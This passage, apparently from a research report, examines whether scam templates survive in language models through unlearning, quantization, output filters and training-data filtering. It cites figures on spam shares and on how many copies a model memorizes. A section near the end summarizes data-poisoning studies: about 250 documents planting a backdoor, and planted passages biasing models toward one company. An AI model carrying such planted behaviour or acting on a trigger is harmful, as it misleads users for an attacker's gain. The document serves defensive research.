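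*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that unlearned text can also return after a little fine-tuning on harmless, loosely related text. In one case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel wrote it again after training on general descriptions of the characters. In another case, the retrained model wrote fragments from elsewhere in the book instead of completing the passage.

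*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning may make a model less likely to express some knowledge while leaving the underlying structure intact, so training on related text can strengthen that structure again. This explanation covers methods that change token probabilities, such as gradient ascent, but not methods that alter a model's internal representations.

For scam templates, the form of the new training text may matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that had learned invented biographies of 200 authors. They made the model unlearn ten of the biographies, then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. One set concerned the same authors but never asked for their names. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same sentence form as the unlearned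 questions.

The second set restored the forgotten names more consistently. After one gradient-ascent run, it restored names within a few training steps, while the questions about the same authors restored none. In a separate test with Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

A scam template often has the same form as a legitimate notice. If a developer made a model unlearn the fake parcel notice and a delivery company later fine-tuned the model on its genuine notices, the model might produce the fake one again. This is speculation, because the experiment tested short answers about invented people rather than whole passages from pretraining. Yoon and colleagues also found that rewriting the unwanted questions in many different sentence forms before unlearning made the answers less likely to return.

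### Recovery through compression

Unlearned text can come back even without further training. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains how this can undo unlearning, which often changes each weight only slightly. Rounding to 4 bits leaves so few possible values that the old and new weights can end up the same.

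Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, and the 4-bit values are 0.1 apart. Both numbers round to 0.3, so the change disappears. If most of the changes disappear like this, the unlearned model compressed to 4 bits is nearly the same as the original model compressed to 4 bits, including its memorized text. With 8 bits, the steps are about 16 times finer, and the two weights round to different values, about 0.319 and 0.338.

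Newer unlearning methods are better at keeping text from returning when a model is compressed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression left one model's score for word-for-word recall of unlearned books at about 0.9. For unlearned news articles, that score rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for recalling facts from the articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weights that can change slightly without the model recalling the text, so that rounding has less effect. In several tests, the compressed model recalled less than the uncompressed one.

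These results show that recovery through compression is avoidable, but a model that passes this test could still recover the text after fine-tuning.

Another option is to prevent the model from memorizing whole passages during pretraining. The Apertus developers changed the pretraining loss to skip selected tokens, so the model is never trained to predict a passage in full. According to *Apertus* (2025), the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters recited book passages they had seen up to 128 times no better than passages they had never seen. Large scam campaigns can involve many more than 128 copies, and the test doesn't cover templates whose names and links change.

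### Filters on the output

A filter can block text that a model has fully memorized. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues encountered such a filter when Gemini 2.5 Pro returned empty answers for passages from well-known novels. Each empty answer came with the label "RECITATION", the book's title and the position of the matching text. The model had evidently begun writing the passage before the filter stopped it.

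*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) notes that one proposed filter, which blocks exact matches with the training data, requires access to that data and misses text that differs slightly from it. The parcel notice would often get through, because changing the shop and city leaves an unbroken match of only about 25 tokens. A filter strict enough to block 25-token matches would also block many licenses and stock phrases that users want.

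### From books to scam templates

Applying these results to scams assumes that models memorize scam templates. The books in these experiments were more likely to be memorized because many are famous and exist in many copies. Across the 81 books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, memorization was much stronger for titles with more ratings on the reader site Goodreads (rank correlation 0.704). A scam template may have even more copies than a bestseller, but developers try to remove spam from their data, and the template's details change from copy to copy.

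It also assumes that post-training affects scam text the same way as other text. Developers train assistants not to help with fraud, which could make scam wording less probable even when the model is already writing a web page. But a fake delivery notice is much closer to an assistant's usual work than a chapter of a novel is. A user's request for a delivery notice can lead the model to the template, so the low chance that the assistant starts writing a web page unasked offers little protection.

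Post-training does not stop all spam, since the gambling phrases and the scam addresses in generated code both came from post-trained models. But a gambling phrase can be a single token, and a model can guess an address, so neither shows that an assistant has kept a whole template.

Researchers could use Olmo 3 to test directly whether post-training removes memorized scam text or hides it, because its training corpus, base model and assistant are all public. They would look for scam templates in the corpus and measure the probability that the base model and the assistant assign to each one. Similar notices written after the training cutoff would serve as a baseline. If the templates scored well above the baseline in the base model but not in the assistant, post-training would probably have removed them, although researchers would need to fine-tune the assistant further to check that they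 did not return. If the templates also scored well above the baseline in the assistant, they would still be in the weights. No published test of this kind is known.

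## What data filtering can and cannot remove

Removing a scam template before training leaves no memorized copy to hide or recover later, except for what the model learns from near-copies. Current filters remove much spam, but few check for fraud. They look for blocklisted addresses, strange layout and poor prose, so a phishing notice in clean English on a new site can pass them. Even a filter that catches nearly every copy of a template can leave enough for a model to memorize it.

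### Address blocklists

The filter that takes the least computing checks only a page's web address. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model for phones, uses a public blocklist called UT1, whose categories include advertising, malware, phishing and adult sites. The filter for Dolma 3 looked for banned words inside addresses, using lists from the earlier RefinedWeb and FineWeb corpora. Ettinger and colleagues report that it removed 2.3 billion of 252.6 billion pages, or 0.9%. Blocklists catch only sites that somebody has reported or whose addresses contain a banned word, so the low figure doesn't mean that spam is rare.

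Free hosting services are particularly hard to filter by domain. The Slovak content farm that Šuppa and colleagues found in FineWeb2 used subdomains of Firebase, a Google hosting service. Blocking Firebase's two domains would remove the whole farm, but a native speaker judged 5 of 19 sampled pages acceptable. At that rate, the block would also remove about 370,000 acceptable pages, although the sample is too small for a firm estimate.

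Links between sites could help identify spam that isn't on any list. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that the usual filters for training data ignore these links, even though Castillo and colleagues showed in 2007 that adding link patterns to page content improves web spam classification. One reason may be that link-based measures have done poorly at selecting training data. The DataComp-LM researchers sorted pages into five groups by PageRank, a score based on incoming links, and none of the groups produced better models than a random sample did. Their experiment did not test whether links can expose scam sites.

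### Extraction of the main text

C4 uses the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, but the developers of RefinedWeb and FineWeb extracted the text themselves to remove more menus and other clutter. Developers still do this. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, rejects Common Crawl's plain text because it contains boilerplate and leftover menus.

Text extraction removes many banners, sidebars and footers, but it relies on a page's layout rather than the meaning of the text, so it keeps a scam notice that appears in the body of a page. It also keeps some advertising. Šuppa and colleagues report an advertising widget whose text appeared in pages from unrelated Slovak sites.

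### Rules on length, symbols and repetition

Simple rules then remove pages that don't look like ordinary prose. Ettinger and colleagues report the share of the original pages that each step removed from Dolma 3. The steps run in sequence, so a page that breaks several rules counts only once.

| Step | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| Address blocklist | 0.9% |
| Very short or very long pages | 40.4% |
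| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% |
| Lines of boilerplate or numbers | 2.8% |
| Pages not in English | 2.4% |
| Too few sentences, or too many suspect ones | 3.7% |

The filtering rules catch keyword lists, pages of prices and the same slogan repeated fifty times, but they are much less effective against fraud written in normal sentences. Ettinger and colleagues describe one step as removing common spam phrases, but their examples, "items in cart" and "read more...", are standard text from shops and blogs.

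The last rule in the table removes any page with fewer than five sentences, so it would remove a page that contained only the parcel notice invented earlier, which has three. The fake renewal notice could pass because it has exactly five sentences, with ordinary words and few numbers. Either notice could pass if it were posted as a comment under a long recipe.

Word lists work best on spam that has its own vocabulary. In the Slovak corpus, a rule that selects pages with at least three listed profanities would cover all the adult spam that Šuppa and colleagues isolated, while selecting only 0.39% of the corpus. Phishing notices have no such vocabulary, because "account", "payment" and "confirm" are just as common in honest messages. *FLUX* (2026) compares four versions of a filtering pipeline, and the final version drops its word list, the bad-words filter, and adds six rules for cleaning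 individual lines.

Lists of spam phrases also go out of date. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, built a vocabulary from a sample of each of 11 Chinese corpora and looked for spam phrases among the tokens. They found 106,671 polluted tokens, 96.4% of which occurred in only one corpus. In yearly snapshots of Common Crawl, gambling tokens overlapped from one year to the next by only 15% on average, compared with 48% for normal tokens. Some spam phrases are also made up of harmless parts. For example, the Chinese words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" together name a gambling brand.

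### Quality classifiers

A trained classifier scores a page based on its text. The one for Dolma 3 learned to distinguish examples of good text from a sample of ordinary web text. The good examples were mostly conversations with assistants and answers from a forum for simple explanations, so the score measures how much a page resembles a helpful answer. A casino's keyword page will probably score badly, but a fake support article with clear steps may score well.

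For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues also sorted web pages into 24 topics and compared quality scores only within each topic. The topics include adult content but not fraud or spam, and in a test the classifier recognized only 57.5% of the adult pages. Of the 9.67 billion web pages that remained after deduplication, 3.15 billion contributed text to the final training mixture. This selection probably removed a lot of spam, although Ettinger and colleagues chose it for its effect on benchmark scores.

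Good benchmark scores can also lead developers to drop older filters. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that the developers of Nemotron-CC, another corpus, stopped applying the simple rules to pages that a classifier had already selected, which kept more text without lowering models' benchmark scores. The rules may still have been useful against spam, because a model can memorize a few scam notices and do just as well on benchmarks.

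### Labels from a language model

A language model can judge each line of a document by its meaning as well as its form. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents. The model classified 2.23% of the lines as promotional or spam and another 1.19% as contact or identification details. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators, with an average kappa of 0.70, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

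Henriksson and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier on these labels to clean 15 million documents. In a test, 12% of the lines it passed as clean were not. They prefer this kind of error to discarding good text, but this lets more spam through.

The classifier also doesn't test for honesty. A friendly invitation to visit and leave impressions or suggestions got one of the highest scores, while a bank's legal footer, which named the bank and its membership in the US deposit insurance system, got one of the lowest. A fluent phishing message could therefore score higher than a real bank's legal footer.

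Filtering with a language model can also be expensive. Šuppa and colleagues estimate that labeling all 26.5 million Slovak documents this way would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, even if the model read only the first 400 characters of each. They instead had a model explore the corpus and write tests for the problems it found, at $2.21 to $2.84 per run. The seven resulting tests scan the full corpus in a total of 0.7 seconds because they use information computed during earlier processing.

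A native speaker's labels supported six of the seven tests. The remaining test selected pages that were no worse than random ones. Without these labels, a developer who trusted the model would have deleted 0.28% of the corpus for no benefit.

### Spam shares before and after cleaning

Measurements of remaining spam are hard to compare because they count different things. In this table, a long token has at least three Chinese characters.

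| Corpus | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, English | Promotional and spam lines | 2.23% |
| FineWeb2, Slovak | Documents in the content farm | 5.32% |
| FineWeb2, Slovak | Words in the same farm | 12.3% |
| ChineseWebText, full version | Polluted long tokens | 2.35% |
| ChineseWebText, cleaner version | Polluted long tokens | 0.50% |
| Common Crawl, Chinese, February 2026 | Polluted long tokens | 79.52% |

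The Slovak farm's pages are more than twice as long as the average page, so it makes up a larger share of the words than of the documents. It was almost absent before 2022 but supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one 2023 crawl, so a developer who tested a filter on older crawls would have seen almost none of the farm's pages.

The Chinese percentages overstate how much of the text is spam. They cover only long tokens, which include repeated advertising phrases but exclude short, common words. In mC4, 25.41% of long tokens were polluted, whereas in an earlier direct count, polluted tokens made up 2.14% of the Chinese text. The pollution categories are also broad enough to include the name of a popular legal game.

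ChineseWebText allows the clearest comparison before and after filtering. Its cleaner version keeps only texts with a quality score above 90%, which cut the corpus by more than half, from 1.42 terabytes to 600 gigabytes. The polluted share fell by almost four fifths. Gambling phrases dropped from 0.22% to 0.02%, but adult phrases stayed at 0.05%. If long tokens are equally common in both versions, about 9% of the original polluted text remained.

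Filtering and deduplication also appear to have reduced pollution in CulturaX, which combines mC4 with OSCAR, another web corpus. In the 2026 audit by Zhang and colleagues, 3.36% of CulturaX's long tokens were polluted, compared with 25.41% for mC4 and 83.38% for OSCAR. The audited versions of mC4 and OSCAR may differ from those used in CulturaX, so this comparison is less exact.

### Why the copies left matter

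If a crawl contains 10,000 copies of a scam template and a filter catches 95% of them, 500 copies remain. Whether a model memorizes a text depends on how often it occurs relative to the rest of the corpus, not on how many copies the filter removed.

The experiments by Wei and colleagues give a rough idea of what 500 copies would do. They planted passages in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Olmo 3's training data is about 11.8 times as large, so 500 copies there are as frequent as 42 copies in the smaller corpus:

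500 / 11.8 ≈ 42

The last column of the table gives the scores that Wei and colleagues measured at the nearest numbers of copies. A score of 0.5 means a test can't distinguish a planted passage from an unseen one.

| Share caught | Copies left of 10,000 | Equivalent in 500 billion tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 847 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 500 | 42 | Between 0.73 and 0.996 |
| 99% | 100 | 8 | Between 0.56 and 0.73 |
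| 99.9% | 10 | 1 | About 0.54 |

A filter that catches 95% of the copies would still leave a clear trace of the template in the model. The filter would have to catch about 99.9% to make the template nearly indistinguishable from unseen text. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the 500 copies would be well above the 256 copies at which the score had already reached 1.0.

These are estimates from book passages in a model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model would probably need fewer copies, while a template whose details vary might need more. The score doesn't measure how often a model writes the text. Kandpal and colleagues found that unprompted repetition rises much faster than the number of copies, so removing 95% of the copies should make the template appear far less than a twentieth as often. The filter is useful, but you can't tell from its success rate alone whether the model has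 stored the template.

A classifier gives nearly identical texts nearly identical scores, so it may catch almost all copies of one spam template and almost none of another. A filter that catches 95% of spam pages overall could still miss every copy of a template that appears 10,000 times.

Deduplication compares pages with one another, so it can remove copies of a scam that reads well enough to pass every other filter. If it catches 95% of the 500 remaining copies, 25 are left, about as frequent as two copies in 500 billion tokens. Filtering can remove the last copy, which deduplication keeps, and spam that differs from page to page. But a gang that rewrites its notice for each site can avoid both a filter's list of known phrases and deduplication's search for near-copies.

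Deduplication also makes expensive filters more affordable. At Dolma 3's removal rate, a developer who pays for each label would save three quarters of the cost by deduplicating first.

### Spam inside good pages

Most filters keep or discard a whole page, which works poorly when spam occupies only part of it, as on the Chinese news page in mC4 with a lottery game's name at its top and bottom. Graf and colleagues tested a similar case by simulating comments with planted text, averaging 37.5 words, on archived pages. Among pages whose comments survived extraction, 5.5% passed all later filters with the planted text and 7.2% with the original comments. The difference was not significant, so the filters' decisions depended mostly on the rest of the page.

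Line-level filtering can remove the spam and keep the article, as can deduplication of repeated passages if the spam is long enough.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted text that looked unnatural but kept about two thirds of planted claims. Rewriting would therefore break up a scam template's wording, but its claim that a fake service is the best choice could survive.

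### Spam that filtering reaches too late

If a developer builds a model's vocabulary from uncleaned text, cleaning the training corpus afterward doesn't remove spam phrases from that vocabulary. This may have happened with GPT-4o. To keep the phrases out, the developer has to clean the text before building the vocabulary or check the vocabulary before training begins.

Such a check need not take much computation. In the 2026 audit, a 0.25% sample of a corpus estimated the share of each kind of pollution with a relative error of about 4%, and processing it was 148 times as fast as a full count.

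Scam sites that nobody has reported are harder to filter out. MetaMask learned of 62 sites through *Scam2Prompt*. If a crawler had visited them before then, MetaMask's blocklist could not have kept them out of a corpus. Lists can also stop receiving updates. PhishFort's, the other list in the study, was discontinued during the research.

A developer can apply the newest blocklists to old crawls before each training run to catch sites reported since those crawls. Adding a site to a blocklist after training does not change what the model has learned.

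### Deliberate poisoning with few documents

An attacker may be able to change a model's behavior with far fewer documents than it takes for the model to memorize a template. Graf and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The number hardly depended on the size of the model or its training data, so developers can't rely on a larger corpus to dilute such an attack.

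A backdoor is a different outcome from a memorized passage, so this result need not conflict with the finding by Wei and colleagues that a larger corpus reduces memorization. One possible explanation for the difference is that a backdoor's trigger appears in no other text, so the rest of the training data does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the output. Ordinary scam templates use common phrases that are followed by many different words in other texts.

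Graf and colleagues tested a kind of influence closer to advertising. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with a small share of planted passages that favored one company over a competitor. The models assigned higher probability to statements favoring that company. At a given share of planted text, the effect was about equally strong in small and large models. But the larger models were trained on more text, and therefore on more planted passages, so the experiment doesn't confirm that a fixed number of such passages is enough.

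Later training on clean examples weakened the preference. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in a 709-million-parameter model. The people behind SolanaAPIs wanted a similar result, since they profit if an assistant recommends their service. A filter for poor writing does little to stop such promotion, because the text can be well written and contain no suspicious phrases.

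### What filtering costs

Stricter filters also remove honest text. A plumber's site with three sentences, a price list and a phone number has too few sentences to pass the Dolma 3 rules, and some of its lines may contain too many digits. The filtered training data would include fewer sites from such small businesses and relatively more from companies that can afford long, polished pages.

Language filters may also remove text written in dialect. Dolma 3's filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives English a probability of at least 65%, and unusual spelling could push a page below that threshold. Šuppa and colleagues note that the FineWeb2 team acknowledges confusion between closely related languages and asks users to review the filtering for their own languages. A dialect without its own category in the classifier is probably even easier to mislabel.

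A developer may gain little from simply raising the filtering thresholds. In the Slovak corpus, Šuppa and colleagues found that stricter limits on language, duplication and agreement between language classifiers would have removed only 13.4% of the content farm, but 48% of all other documents. Three additional language classifiers all labeled 87% of the farm's pages as Slovak, and deduplication software found almost no near-copies among them.

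Filtering could also make a model worse at recognizing scams, though the evidence is indirect. GPT-4o's trouble explaining its own polluted tokens may result from such filtering, and a moderator who used a model like that to find gambling advertisements might get poor results.

### Keeping labeled examples

A developer could keep some scam text and label it as fraudulent, much as consumer advice sites reprint phishing letters with a warning. The model could then learn both the wording and the fact that it is a scam. The ParaPO experiments give this idea some support, because they showed that a model can learn to copy less or more depending on an instruction in the system prompt. A warning label might similarly discourage the model from repeating the text that follows.

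The same experiments are also an argument against labeling scams, because the text stayed in the model's weights. Anyone who removed the label's effect through further training could still get the scams from the model.

Labels can also get lost, since extraction software might discard a warning banner and keep the letter below it. Developers also cut training text into fixed-length sequences, and Wei and colleagues note that this can split an ordinary document between two sequences. In a long article about fraud, the warning could end up in one sequence and the phishing letter in the next.

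No known published experiment compares otherwise identical models trained with labeled scams, unlabeled scams and no scams. Until one does, a sensible compromise would be to keep a few varied examples, put a warning directly beside each and replace all phone numbers and links. The model could still learn what a scam looks like but would have no real contact details to repeat.

### Checking addresses in the output

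A check on the model's answers can use information that didn't exist when training began. Before an answer reaches the user, a program looks up every web address in current blocklists and can remove a listed address or show a warning. This also catches a placeholder address that was harmless at training time but that a criminal has since registered, which no filter on the training data could have identified as a scam.

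The choice of list matters, because the detectors in *Scam2Prompt* flagged the 62 sites that were on neither blocklist. The study can't show how many scams the detectors would miss, because it counted an address as malicious only if a detector had flagged it.

An invented address that nobody has registered won't be on any blocklist. A program can check whether the domain exists and how recently somebody registered it, and a coding assistant can leave the address blank if it has no trusted source for it. New businesses also have new domains, so a warning is more appropriate for a recently registered domain than an automatic block.

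People who run a downloaded model don't benefit from checks on a company's servers, but their own software can check addresses against a blocklist. MetaMask and PhishFort built their lists into browser extensions, and a code editor could check an address before it runs a program. Address checks don't catch a fake support number or a message that asks the reader to reply with a password.
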